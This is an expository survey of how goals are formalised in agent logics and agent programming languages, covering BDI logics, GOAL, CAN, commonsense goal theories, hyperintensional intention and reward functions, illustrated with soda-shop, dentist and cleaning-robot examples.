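# Goals in agent logics: how they are represented, and when they count as achieved, achievable or blocked

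## What does a logic need in order to describe an agent's goals?

In computer science, an agent is a program, or a robot running one, that senses its environment and acts in it without step-by-step instruction in order to meet certain objectives. Researchers call these objectives the agent's goals, and they call its information about how things stand its beliefs. These everyday words have technical meanings here. A belief, for example, may be no more than a sentence in a database. "Goal" is harder to define than "belief", because researchers use it in too many ways for a single definition to fit, as van Riemsdijk (2006) found when surveying the field in *Cognitive Agent Programming*. In all these uses, a goal motivates the agent, so it helps to explain why the agent acts.

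Formal work on goals uses two kinds of language. Theorists use agent logics to describe, from outside, what an agent believes, wants and will do, and to prove what follows. Programmers use agent programming languages to write an agent's initial beliefs and plans, which an interpreter then executes. Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, describes the gap between the two as a lasting problem of agent research. Simply executing the logics cannot close this gap. Critics pointed out that many of these logics lack a complete set of axioms and that computing with them is slow. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, responded by giving up some of their logic's expressive power to build working systems, including an air-traffic manager then being tested at Sydney airport.

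### A trip to the shop

A thirsty agent decides to buy a can of soda. It goes to the shop and finds that the soda has run out, but the shop has bottles of water.

In this story from Sardina and Padgham's *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (2007), the agent has two goals. It wants to quench its thirst, and it wants to buy soda only as a means to that. A human shopper would readily pick up the water instead of the soda. For a program to do the same, someone has to specify exactly what has become of each goal when the agent sees the empty shelf, and that takes some notation.

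### States, actions and paths

A state is the way the world is at one moment. An action, such as walking to the shop, leads from one state to another, and so does an event outside the agent's control, such as another customer taking the last can. A path is a sequence of states linked by actions and events, and it represents one way things could happen.

A state usually has several possible futures. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, therefore model a world as a time tree, with a single past and a branching future. If one branch from a point is labelled "buy water" and another "go home", the agent can choose between them. Each label also records whether the attempt succeeded or failed, because a failed attempt changes the world too. In their example, a thief who tries to rob a bank and fails leaves the world in a different condition from a thief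 who never tried.

Three temporal operators describe what happens along one path. The Greek letters φ and ψ stand for any formulas.

- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is true of a path if φ holds at some point on it. The starting point counts, so a condition that already holds makes ◇φ true at once.
- □φ, "always φ", is true of a path if φ holds at every point on it, again from the start.
- φ U ψ, "φ until ψ", is true of a path if ψ holds at some point and φ holds at every point before that. Rao and Georgeff use a weak version, which is also true if φ simply holds for ever and ψ never comes.

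If the future branches, the logic must also specify which paths a formula refers to. Rao and Georgeff write optional(◇φ) when φ eventually becomes true on at least one path from the present point, and inevitable(◇φ) when it does on every path. In their examples, it is optional that John will eventually visit London and inevitable that the world will eventually end. For the agent in the shop, optional(◇quenched) holds as long as the agent gets a drink on some path, but the stronger inevitable(◇quenched) fails if the agent can leave and stay thirsty.

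### Belief and goal as operators

The agent does not see the tree. Before it sets out it may not know whether the shop has soda. Logicians represent such ignorance by a set of worlds, all those the agent considers possible in its present situation, and define belief as truth throughout the set:

BEL(φ) is true at time t if and only if φ is true at t in every world the agent then considers possible.

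Suppose the agent considers two worlds possible, one in which the shop has soda and water and one in which it has only water. The agent believes that there is water, but has no belief about whether there is soda. Each world is a time tree, so the model can distinguish the agent's lack of information, represented by several worlds, from its options, represented by several branches within one world.

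BEL is a modal operator, a symbol that turns a formula into a new formula whose truth depends on worlds besides the actual one. The usual axioms for BEL make the agent's beliefs consistent. They also make the agent aware of what it believes. If it believes φ, it believes that it does, and if it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not. Under these axioms the agent also believes every logical truth and every consequence of its beliefs, an idealisation that Khan lists among the standing problems of the possible-worlds approach.

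Goals get the same treatment with a different set of worlds. For each situation there is a set of goal worlds, in which things go as the agent wants, and

GOAL(φ) is true at time t if and only if φ is true at t in every one of the agent's goal worlds.

The formula inside the brackets is the goal condition. The whole formula, including the operator, is true when the agent has that goal, and having the goal is the goal attitude. Since there is always at least one goal world, no agent in this logic can have both φ and its negation as goals at the same time. Rao and Georgeff deliberately impose this restriction on goals but allow desires to conflict.

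The other founding logic, that of Cohen and Levesque in *Intention is choice with commitment*, has no branches inside a world. Each world is a single line of events, and an agent that wants a soda has goal worlds in which it gets one somewhere along the line. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, rename the goal operator "preference" because it picks out the worlds an agent prefers among those it believes possible. In this logic one can write that the agent will get its soda, but there is no "optional" operator for writing that it could. In Rao and Georgeff's trees one can write that it could, but, as Khan observes, the language has no way to pick out the branch that events will actually follow.

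### From Bratman to the programming languages

Most of this work descends from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires alone cannot explain how people decide what to do. People have too little time to keep weighing every desire afresh, so they settle on some courses of action and do not reconsider them without good reason. Bratman called these settled choices intentions, and beliefs, desires and intentions gave the field its label, BDI. He offered no formal semantics. Cohen and Levesque constructed one in which intention is a compound of belief, goal, time and action, while Rao and Georgeff, at about the same time, gave intention its own operator. Meanwhile, engineers had built the Procedural Reasoning System, an architecture with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and in 1993 Yoav Shoham proposed, with the language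 AGENT-0, that people should program agents directly in mental terms. In 1996 Rao reduced the Procedural Reasoning System to a small textual language, AgentSpeak, because the code of the implemented systems had become too complex for anyone to relate it to the logics. Ten years later van Riemsdijk still considered that relation an open issue. Koen Hindriks and colleagues designed 3APL, whose programs can revise their own plans as they run. Two later languages, GOAL and CAN (the Conceptual Agent Notation), made the wanted state an explicit part of the program. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, gave GOAL a logic for proving programs correct. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, by Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, presented CAN. Sardina and Padgham wrote their soda story for a descendant of CAN named CANPLAN2.

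### What an agent program contains

A running program represents beliefs with a belief base, B, which is a set of sentences, rather than with possible worlds. The interpreter tests a condition φ by checking whether φ follows logically from B, written B ⊨ φ. This keeps the idea behind BEL, since φ follows from B exactly when φ is true in every situation that makes all of B true. As with BEL, not believing something differs from believing its opposite. If B contains only "the shop is open", then neither "there is soda" nor "there is no soda" follows from it.

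The programmer also supplies a plan library, a collection of rules of the form

e : ψ ← P

Here e is an event the agent must respond to, ψ is a context condition, and P is the plan body, the program to run if ψ follows from the belief base. A rule for the thirsty agent might look like this:

thirsty : ShopOpen ← goToShop ; !getSoda ; drink

The semicolons mean "and then". The exclamation mark posts a new event, getSoda, and the interpreter looks for further rules with that event at their head. Several rules may match one event, and if the plan body from one of them fails, the interpreter tries another. Sardina and Padgham explain that in this design the programmer writes small plans in advance and the agent chooses among them as late as possible, with the alternatives making up for the lack of planning from scratch.

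What it means to execute such a program is a matter for transition rules. A configuration ⟨B, P⟩ pairs the current beliefs with the program still to run. (Full versions carry more components, such as a record of the actions done so far.) A transition rule has its premises above a line, and below the line the single step of execution that they license. This is the rule for a test, written ?φ in a plan body:

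```
          B ⊨ φ
  ---------------------
  ⟨B, ?φ⟩  →  ⟨B, nil⟩
```

If φ follows from the belief base, the test is over in one step and nothing (nil) remains to run. The rule for sequences takes a step as its premise:

```
       ⟨B, P1⟩  →  ⟨B′, P1′⟩
  -------------------------------
  ⟨B, P1 ; P2⟩  →  ⟨B′, P1′ ; P2⟩
```

If P1 can take a step on its own, the sequence "P1 and then P2" can take the same step, leaving P2 still to run. The rule for an action has the action's precondition above the line and, below it, a step that updates the belief base with the action's effects. None of these rules covers a test whose condition does not follow from B, or an action whose precondition does not, so that part of the program cannot take a step.

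### States wanted and tasks wanted

The plan rule for thirst has an event, a condition and some actions, but it doesn't state that the agent should end up not thirsty. De Boer and colleagues call this kind of goal, such as "drink water", a goal-to-do. They contrast it with a goal-to-be, which describes the state the agent wants, such as "not be thirsty". Other researchers call the first kind procedural and the second declarative. Goals in the logics are declarative, because GOAL applies to a formula. The early languages had only procedural goals, called commitments in AGENT-0, intentions in AgentSpeak and goals in 3APL. De Boer and colleagues point out that all of these are structures built from actions, much like plans.

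The designers used ready-made procedures because their systems had to act in surroundings that kept changing. In Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic example, the wind can shift while the program is still calculating a landing sequence, and a perfect answer for the old wind is of little use. An agent that has only a description of the wanted state must work out how to reach it, which may take a long time, while an agent with a ready-made procedure can start at once. Winikoff and colleagues give a second argument for procedures, using the example of an agent that has the goal of stopping the rain. The agent presumably can't control the weather, so it makes no sense for it to adopt this goal, and requiring every goal to come with some plan helps to exclude such goals.

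Winikoff and colleagues point out that a program that stores only the task, and not the reason for doing it, cannot check whether the goal has been achieved, has become impossible, or interferes with another goal. Whether a plan succeeds or fails does not determine whether its goal is achieved or still achievable. In their example, a hungry cat plans to climb a chair to reach food on a table. If someone takes the food away while the cat is climbing, the cat completes its plan but finds the table empty. If someone moves the chair instead, the plan fails, but the cat can still reach the food by way of a shelf.

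The two newer languages, GOAL and CAN, fix this by storing the wanted state. A GOAL agent keeps a goal base, a set of sentences describing states it wants, beside its belief base. CAN combines the two kinds of goal in one construct, Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve s by using P, and fail if f becomes true". The interpreter tests both the success condition s and the failure condition f against the belief base. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge showed that programmers can also define several types of declarative goal in an extended version of AgentSpeak by writing their plans in certain fixed patterns. Programmers have to follow these patterns by convention, whereas GOAL and CAN have declarative goals built in.

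### Achieved, achievable, blocked

The agent in front of the empty shelf has no soda and is still thirsty, so it has achieved neither goal. Whether a goal is achieved depends only on the present state or, from the agent's side, on what follows from B, regardless of how much of the plan is complete. If a friend had given the agent a glass of lemonade on the way, its thirst would have been gone with the plan half done.

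Whether the goals are achievable depends on which future paths are possible from the current state. Quenching the thirst is achievable because on one path the agent buys water and drinks it. Buying soda may also be achievable if a delivery is due on Thursday, but not if the manufacturer has gone out of business and no cans are left anywhere. The shop could look the same in both cases.

The attempt to buy soda is blocked in both cases, meaning that no transition rule allows a next step given the agent's beliefs and plan library. A goal can also be unachievable without being blocked. If the last can in the world is sold while the agent is still walking to the shop, the agent can no longer buy soda, but it can still take each step of the walk as planned. When the attempt to buy soda is blocked, so is the plan to quench the agent's thirst with soda, but the goal of quenching its thirst is not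 blocked if the library has another rule that uses water.

Programs go wrong when they confuse these three facts. An AgentSpeak agent, as Sardina and Padgham describe it, may give up on quenching its thirst because its current plan cannot take a step, and so treat a blocked plan as an unachievable goal. An agent written in CAN may make the opposite mistake and wait in the shop indefinitely for soda because nobody has shown that getting soda is impossible. What an agent believes about each fact can also differ from the fact itself. For example, if there is one more can in the back room, some path from the present state still leads to soda that afternoon, but an agent with nothing about back rooms in its belief base has no reason to ask.

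## Why is having a goal different from the condition it aims at?

While the agent in the shop is thirsty, "its thirst is quenched" is false and "it has the goal of quenching its thirst" is true. Once it has drunk a bottle of water, its thirst is quenched and it no longer has the goal. In general, a goal condition can be true or false whether or not any agent has the matching goal attitude, just as it can rain whether or not anyone wants it to.

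Conditions and attitudes also follow different logical rules. If φ implies ψ, every state that meets φ also meets ψ, but an agent with the goal φ doesn't necessarily have the goal ψ. The standard example in this literature is a trip to the dentist. A patient wants a filling and believes it will hurt, but does not want the pain. In every future the patient expects, the filling comes with pain, so we can't tell from those futures alone which of the two the patient wants.

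### Goals as chosen worlds

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) wanted a theory in which agents need not intend every side effect they foresee. Their goal operator does not achieve this by itself, because GOAL(φ) means that φ is true in every goal world, and the agent selects its goal worlds from among those it considers possible. Meyer and colleagues read GOAL(φ) as "the agent chooses φ to be true".

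Suppose the patient considers three worlds possible:

- The patient gets the filling and has pain.
- The patient stays at home and has neither filling nor pain.
- The dentist starts drilling and gives up, so the patient has pain but no filling.

The patient believes that fillings hurt, so there is no world with a painless filling. If the patient has a filling as a goal, they must select only worlds that contain one, which leaves just the world with both a filling and pain. Pain is therefore true in every selected world, so the patient also has pain as a goal.

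The same reasoning works for any φ and ψ. If φ logically implies ψ, an agent that has φ as a goal also has ψ as a goal, because ψ is true in every selected world where φ is true. The same holds if the agent merely believes that φ implies ψ, because the selected worlds are all among those it considers possible. For the same reason, the agent has everything it believes as a goal, so a patient who is sure that the sun will rise tomorrow has the sunrise as a goal.

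The operator can be defended as a literal account of what the agent chooses, but it then fails to separate what the agent wants from what it tolerates. Meyer and colleagues' description fits this reading: they call the operator a desire already filtered by the agent's beliefs about what is realisable. Someone who decides to go to the dentist does choose a future with pain in it, but would not look for pain elsewhere if the dentist turned out to be gentle.

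Cohen and Levesque draw the missing distinction later, when they define intention. An agent intends only what it has as a persistent goal, which is roughly a goal it keeps until it believes the condition is true or never will be. Suppose the dentist offers an anaesthetic. The patient now considers a painless filling possible and selects worlds that contain one. Pain is no longer a goal, although the patient has not suffered it and does not believe it has become impossible. Pain was therefore never a persistent goal, so the patient never intended it.

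This solution works only if the patient's belief can change. If the patient stays convinced that fillings hurt and the treatment goes ahead, nothing removes the goal of pain before the pain arrives, so the goal still counts as persistent. Rao and Georgeff set a stronger requirement, that an agent should be free not to want the pain even if it will always believe, whatever happens, that the pain is inevitable. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) reports that later BDI logics did not adopt the stepwise definition and instead took intention as a basic notion.

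Rao and Georgeff meet their own requirement by allowing goal worlds that the agent does not consider possible. Suppose the patient has two goal worlds. In the first, which is a cut-down version of a world the patient considers possible, the filling hurts. In the second, which corresponds to no world the patient considers possible, the filling is painless. The filling is a goal because the patient gets it in both worlds. Pain is not a goal, however firmly the patient believes the filling will hurt, because it is absent from the second world.

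Believed side effects are then no longer a problem, but logical ones still are. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that goals in their logic remain closed under implication, so an agent with the goals φ and φ → ψ also has the goal ψ. The agent also has every logical truth as a goal. A patient who wants a filling therefore has the goal "a filling or an earthquake", since that is true in every world with a filling. Meyer and colleagues describe another repair, by Su and colleagues, which replaces the set of selected worlds with a more flexible structure. This blocks the step from wanting a filling to wanting pain, but an agent that prefers φ and ψ together no longer has to prefer φ. Someone who wants soup and bread, for example, might not count as wanting soup.

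### Goals as sentences in a goal base

De Boer and colleagues do without goal worlds. In their language GOAL, which happens to share its name with the operator above, a mental state is a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩ of a belief base Σ and a goal base Γ. Σ must be consistent, and every sentence γ in Γ must meet three conditions:

- (i) γ does not follow from Σ, so the agent does not already believe it.
- (ii) γ is not a contradiction.
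- (iii) If γ logically implies a sentence γ′, and γ′ also meets (i) and (ii), then γ′ is in Γ too.

The language has an operator for each base:

- Bφ is true if and only if φ follows from Σ.
- Gφ is true if and only if φ is an element of Γ.

To find out what the agent believes, one may combine all the sentences in Σ and draw conclusions from them together. Goals do not combine in this way, because condition (iii) looks at the consequences of one goal at a time. The axioms for G correspond to the three conditions:

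- A3: ¬G(false). No agent has a contradiction as a goal.
- A4: Bφ → ¬Gφ. An agent does not have as a goal what it already believes.
- A5: if φ → ψ is a logical truth, then ¬Bψ → (Gφ → Gψ). An agent has the logical consequences of each goal as goals, except those it already believes.

Under A4, nothing an agent believes can be one of its goals. This reverses Cohen and Levesque's principle that whatever an agent believes is also one of its goals. A4 also rules out logical truths as goals, because the agent believes all of them.

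In the dentist example, let Σ contain "if I get a filling, I will have pain", and let Γ contain "I get a filling". Pain follows from the two sentences together, but not from "I get a filling" alone. Condition (iii) doesn't use Σ to derive consequences, so pain is not a goal unless a programmer adds it to Γ. "A filling or an earthquake" does follow from "I get a filling" alone, so it is a goal as long as the agent doesn't believe it.

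Let p be "there is bread in the house" and q be "there is milk in the house". Suppose an agent believes p, so Σ = {p}, and has the goal p ∧ q. This goal can stay in the goal base Γ because it does not follow from p. It entails both p and q. Condition (i) keeps p out of Γ because the agent already believes p, and condition (iii) puts q in because the agent does not believe q. So G(p ∧ q) and Gq are true, but Gp is false. That is, the agent wants both bread and milk, and it wants milk, but it does not want bread.

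The goal base contains exactly four sentences built from p and q alone, counting equivalent sentences once: p ∧ q, q, p → q and p ↔ q. The other consequences of p ∧ q, such as p ∨ q, follow from p, so the agent already believes them.

Now the agent buys milk and comes to believe q as well. Σ = {p, q} implies p ∧ q and all its consequences, so condition (i) excludes all four goals. The agent no longer has the goal because it now believes that the goal condition is true.

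**What does not follow.** De Boer and colleagues collect the main differences between G and the chosen-worlds operator in a lemma with four parts.

- Gp and G(p → q) do not imply Gq. Neither p nor p → q implies q alone, and goals do not combine.
- G(p ∧ (p → q)) does not imply Gq either. This time a single goal does imply q, but if the agent already believes q, then A4 excludes it.
- Gφ and Gψ do not imply G(φ ∧ ψ).
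- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then Gφ is true exactly when Gψ is.

An agent can have two goals without having their conjunction as a goal. In an example from de Boer and colleagues, an agent has the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, but it does not follow that it wants to be in both places at once. These are achievement goals, so the agent can reach them at different times, for example by seeing a film at eight and being home by eleven. The rules even allow an agent to have both φ and ¬φ as goals, such as a door being open and the same door being closed. By A4, this is possible only while the agent has no belief about whether the door is open. Once it sees that the door is open, having the door open is no longer a goal, but having it closed still is.

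Goals do combine in the chosen-worlds logic, but the film-goer still does not get the goal of being in both places at once. The goals ◇home and ◇movies combine into ◇home ∧ ◇movies, "at home at some time and at the movies at some time", and not into ◇(home ∧ movies). Each condition has its own temporal operator, so the two visits can happen at different times. Sentences in GOAL's goal base have no temporal operators, so a stored conjunction can only mean "both at the same time", and the rules for the attitude have to keep the goals separate.

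### Wanting as an event

Hobbs and Gordon's *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* formalises "the way people think they think" in ordinary first-order logic, without modal operators or goal bases. To do so, it treats states and events as individual things, called eventualities. An eventuality may really exist or be merely possible, just as a planned house may or may not get built.

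The formula goal(e, a) means that the eventuality e is a goal of the agent a. The primed formula goal′(g, e, a) means that g is the eventuality of a's having e as a goal, which gives the wanting its own name. If e is the light being on, then g is a's wanting the light on, and g can exist when the light is off and e does not exist. The goal condition and the goal attitude are therefore separate objects, and each can have its own causes and effects.

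Hobbs and Gordon use this to explain where subgoals come from. Their starting point is a simple rule. If an agent has the goal e2, and e1 causes e2, then the agent also has the goal e1. But an agent that knows nothing about light switches will not want to flip one, and an agent with a false theory about switches may want to flip the wrong one. So what matters is whether the agent believes that e1 causes e2. They also want to express that the agent has one goal because it has the other. The final axiom, rewritten here in standard notation, is

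goal′(g2, e2, a) ∧ cause′(e0, e1, e2) ∧ believe(a, e0) ∧ etc → ∃g1 [goal′(g1, e1, a) ∧ cause(g2, g1) ∧ subgoal(e1, e2, a)]

Here e0 is the causal connection between e1 and e2. The axiom means that if agent a wants e2 and believes that e1 causes e2, this want normally causes a to want e1 as a subgoal of e2. Causation between wants therefore runs in the opposite direction to causation between the things wanted. For example, wanting a light on causes a to want to flip the switch that turns it on.

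The word "normally" corresponds to the clause etc, which stands for unstated conditions that a reasoner assumes to hold unless it has evidence against them. This makes the rule defeasible, meaning it can have exceptions. It needs exceptions because there may be several ways to reach a goal. Soda, water and lemonade would each quench the agent's thirst, and without the clause the agent would have to want all three. Hobbs and Gordon leave the selection to "the mystery of the agent's free choice".

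The axiom also handles the dentist's patient well, because it implies that someone who wants an effect wants its cause, but not that they want the cause's other effects. A patient who wants a filling therefore wants to visit the dentist, but need not want the pain the visit will also cause. The theory still allows a patient to want pain for some other reason.

If wants have effects, they can also be used to define when an action is an attempt. Hobbs and Gordon imagine that Pat wants to meet Chris and drives to the grocery store, where Chris happens to be shopping. The drive helps to bring about the meeting, but Pat does not know that Chris is there and is not trying to meet anyone. Under their definition, an agent tries to reach a goal only if having some action as a subgoal of it causes the agent to do that action. A description of only the drive and the meeting would not show whether Pat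 was trying to meet Chris.

Hobbs and Gordon's theory also differs from Rao and Georgeff's on self-knowledge. Rao and Georgeff have an axiom that an agent with a goal believes it has that goal. Hobbs and Gordon allow goals that an agent does not know about, and accept only the reverse rule, that people who believe they have a goal usually have it.

### Goals and effort

In 2006 van Riemsdijk had found no definition that fitted every use of "goal" in the field. Two years later van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, proposed one. They began with a description of the condition. A goal represents preferred progressions, or paths, of a system. This covers several kinds of goal, each with its own formula:

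- ◇φ for the goal of achieving φ;
- □φ for the goal of maintaining φ;
- ◇done(a) for the goal of having performed the action a;
- ◇(Bφ ∨ B¬φ) for the goal of finding out whether φ is true.

But software engineers use the same formulas for a different purpose. An engineer who checks a vending machine may write ◇φ to require that a can eventually drops, and then prove that the machine's program guarantees it. The formula describes what the engineer prefers. The machine need not contain any representation of that preference that it could use if the can gets stuck. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore added to their definition that a goal is a mental attitude towards progressions "that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about". An agent can use such an attitude to decide what to do, for instance to look for a new plan after the old one has failed.

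The sunrise in Cohen and Levesque's logic is not a goal by this standard, since nobody makes an effort to bring it about. The definition also seems to exclude goals that an agent has adopted but set aside for now, because the agent is making no effort towards those either. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that this may look like a contradiction, but answer that a suspended goal becomes active as soon as that is possible and useful. The effort may therefore come later, and having a goal is closer to being ready to make an effort than to making one, though they do not say how ready the agent must be.

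### When are two goals the same?

GOAL distinguishes wanting a filling from wanting the pain that comes with it, but the last part of the lemma shows that it cannot distinguish goals whose conditions are logically equivalent. In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that a theory of intention has to make these finer distinctions. A notion is hyperintensional if replacing a sentence with an equivalent one can change whether the notion applies. Intention is a narrower notion than goal, but the dentist problem is the same for both.

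They reject four principles, each of which would extend an agent's intentions automatically. If an agent intends φ, it should not automatically intend ψ on the ground that

1. φ logically implies ψ;
2. φ necessarily implies ψ, or the agent knows that it does;
3. φ and ψ are logically equivalent;
4. φ and ψ are necessarily equivalent, or the agent knows that they are.

A person may intend to keep to a vegan diet but not intend to avoid cysteine, simply because they have never heard of it. Khaitovich and Özgün hold that even a perfect reasoner need not intend what it foresees, because people intend only what they believe they have control over. Logicians often treat similar gaps in belief as departures from an ideal reasoner, but on this view the same defence doesn't work for intention.

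In one of their examples, a patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment lowers the chance of losing them to 50 per cent. By agreeing to treatment, he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance. He does not intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance, although he knows the two are equivalent. In another example, a citizen lives under a monarch who always spends tax money on official ceremonies. She knows that "her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" are true in exactly the same circumstances. She intends to pay her taxes, but she does not intend the spending on ceremonies, which she cannot control.

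**Decision problems as partitions.** Khaitovich and Özgün build on a proposal by Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein, who tie intentions to the agent's decision problem, the question it is trying to settle. Beddor and Goldstein represent this problem as a partition, which divides all possible worlds into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete solution. An agent can intend only what its partition can express. In their more refined version, this keeps many side effects from counting as intended, but two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds still divide the worlds in the same way, so the citizen who intends to pay her taxes must also intend the ceremonies.

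The partition account faces a further difficulty in the case of a railway clerk. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), and the clerk looks for it in a pile of 48 tickets. The clerk knows that the code means platform 2 at 13:00, but is only matching a number. Khaitovich and Özgün judge that the clerk intends to hand over a ticket for that train but does not intend that the customer should leave from platform 2. Sorting worlds by train number produces the same cells as sorting them by platform and hour together, so on the partition account the clerk cannot intend the train without also intending the platform and the time.

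**Decision problems as basic objects.** Their solution is to stop building decision problems out of worlds. A model has a stock of problems with no internal structure, and an operation ⊕ that joins two problems into a larger one. A function s assigns to each atomic sentence the problems that it at least partly solves. If a sentence partly solves a problem, it also partly solves every larger problem that contains it. Rules extend s to compound sentences, and their combined effect is simple: a sentence built with "not", "and" and "or" addresses a problem exactly when every atomic sentence in it does. At each world w, the agent is working on one problem, f(w). Then

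Iφ, "the agent intends φ", is true at w if and only if f(w) is in s(φ) and φ is true in all the worlds that satisfy the agent's intentions at w.

The condition on worlds is the chosen-worlds idea again, and the condition on f(w) rules out some of the propositions that meet it. Khaitovich and Özgün refute all four principles with a model that has one world and three problems. To apply the model to the citizen, let problem a be whether to pay, b what the money goes on, and c = a ⊕ b the two together. Let p be "her taxes are paid" and q "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies", both true in the model's one world. Set s(p) = {a, c} and s(q) = {b, c}, and let the citizen be working on a. She intends p, because p is true and addresses a. She does not intend q, because q is true but does not address a. Since p and q are true in the same worlds, principles 2 and 4 fail. The sentence p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q)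 is logically equivalent to p, but it contains q and so does not address a. She therefore does not intend it, and principles 1 and 3 fail too.

Some inferences are still valid. No agent intends both φ and ¬φ, and intending φ and intending ψ is equivalent to intending both together, so Iφ ∧ Iψ is equivalent to I(φ ∧ ψ). If ψ necessarily implies φ, an agent that intends ψ also intends φ, provided that φ addresses its decision problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms are sound and complete, which means that the formulas derivable from them are exactly those true in every such model. The table compares their logic with the earlier ones.

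| Does an agent with goal φ also have goal ψ, if… | Cohen and Levesque | Rao and Georgeff | De Boer and colleagues | Khaitovich and Özgün (intentions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ logically implies ψ? | yes | yes | unless it believes ψ | only if ψ addresses its problem |
| it believes or knows that φ implies ψ? | yes | not always | not always | only if ψ addresses its problem |
| φ and ψ are logically equivalent? | yes | yes | yes | only if ψ addresses its problem |
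| Do goals φ and ψ combine into φ ∧ ψ? | yes | yes | not always | yes |

The combination rule needs care in the film-goer's case because Khaitovich and Özgün's language has no temporal operators. An agent that intends "at home" and "at the movies" would intend to be in both places at once, so the sentences themselves have to specify the time, as in "at home at eleven". Khaitovich and Özgün also note that philosophers dispute the rule, arguing that it pushes agents towards a single intention covering everything they mean to do.

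A more serious worry is that the filter does not represent control. The examples are persuasive because the citizen cannot influence the monarch, but the model excludes the ceremonies only because the modeller omitted a from s(q). Khaitovich and Özgün criticise earlier logics for filtering intentions by what the agent is aware of, since people are often well aware of side effects they don't intend. Their own filter is better motivated but similar in form, and they list a formal account of control as future work.

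This matters less for a GOAL program than one might expect. GOAL already stores "Her taxes are paid" and "her paid taxes are spent on ceremonies" as separate goals, because they are different sentences connected only by the customs of the monarchy. It cannot separate logically equivalent pairs such as p and p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q). Any belief base that supports one also supports the other, so the program would drop both goals at the same moment.

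### The form and the content of a goal

Two ways of writing the same goal can differ in how useful they are to the agent. To describe this, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate the form of a goal representation from its content, which is the behaviour it favours. They borrow the distinction from linguistics, where "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but have the same meaning.

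Their main example is reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes the goal as a reward function that assigns a number to each experience. The agent learns from these rewards and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. They take a reward function to express a ranking of policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Doubling every reward leaves this ranking unchanged, so the goal is the same.

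Other changes to a goal's form accidentally change its content. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, adds a reward for each day on which the running time improves on the day before. The best policy is now to alternate between getting slower and getting faster, collecting the reward for each improvement. To preserve the original goal, the runner must also add a penalty for getting slower. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 theorem that gives the exact form such additions must have to leave the best behaviour unchanged in general.

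Some content can't be expressed at all in a given form. Abel and others proved in 2021 that certain divisions of policies into good and bad match no reward function of the most common type, in which the reward depends on the current situation and not on what happened before. Suppose a driver should keep to the same side of the road on the way out and on the way back, and either side will do. The policies left-left and right-right are good, and left-right and right-left are bad. Each policy's value is its reward for the trip out plus its discounted reward for the trip back. The two good policies contain the same four rewards as the two bad ones, so both pairs have the same total value, and the good policies can't both be worth more than both bad ones. A formula can easily state this goal if it may refer to both trips.

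Abel and Ho argue that the choice between two forms of a goal can matter even when their content is nearly the same. Someone who wants to eat out less could adopt the goal of cooking at home more. The behaviour is much the same, but it is easier to start planning from one dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

On this view, the railway clerk's two descriptions, "train (2;13)" and "platform 2 at 13:00", seem to have the same content in different forms, since they pick out the same ticket every time. Khaitovich and Özgün count them as different intentions. The disagreement depends partly on which situations are considered. The railway might move the train to platform 1. If it does, a clerk who is matching the number will still hand over the same ticket, but a clerk who wants the customer on platform 2 will look for a different one. The two descriptions then favour different policies,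 so they differ in content by Abel and Ho's standard too.

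## How do an agent's goals depend on its circumstances?

A goal base lists what an agent wants at one moment, but not why or under what conditions. For example, it does not record that the agent wants a drink because it is thirsty, or that it would want an umbrella if it rained. To make an agent's goals depend on its situation, a programmer has to write conditions into the program. These can determine when the agent has a goal, when it pursues that goal, or when it uses a particular plan for it.

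*Goal Representation for BDI Agent Systems* (Braubach, Pokahr and colleagues, 2005) describes a robot that cleans a building such as a museum by day and patrols it at night. When the robot sees a piece of waste, it gets the goal of removing it. It works on this goal only during the day and when it is not charging its battery. How it removes the waste depends on other facts, such as whether it already knows of a waste bin that isn't full.

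Suppose the robot sees a paper cup just before nightfall. It should keep the goal overnight and remove the cup in the morning. A programmer who attaches a condition to the wrong thing gets different behaviour:

- If daytime is a condition for having the goal, the goal disappears at nightfall. By morning the robot has patrolled its way to another room, where it sees no cup, so nothing brings the goal back.
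- If daytime is a condition in every cleaning plan, the robot still has the goal at night but has no plan it can use. In Jadex, the agent framework that Braubach and colleagues built, a goal of this type fails when the agent runs out of plans. The robot therefore gives up on the cup for good.
- If knowing of a bin is a condition for having the goal, a robot in an unfamiliar building never gets the goal, and so has no reason to look for a bin.

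### Rules that create goals

In CANPLAN2, Sardina and Padgham put the conditions for having a goal in a motivation library, which contains rules of the form

ψ ⇝ Goal(s, !e, f)

The right-hand side is CAN's goal construct, with success condition s, failure condition f and an event e in place of a plan. If ψ follows from the belief base, the agent may adopt that goal. Their example is a cleaning robot, which they borrow from Rao:

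RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy ⇝ Goal(¬RoomDirty, !clean, HasWork)

An idle robot that believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal that the room not be dirty. It drops this goal if it comes to believe that it has other work.

The interpreter applies these rules at the end of each execution cycle, after the agent has executed one step of a plan and received new sensor information. It creates the goal if ψ follows from the belief base and the agent is not already pursuing the same goal at the top level. Without the second condition, a robot in a dirty room could start a new cleaning task in every cycle. The goal becomes active only if the agent believes neither s nor f and has a relevant plan for the event.

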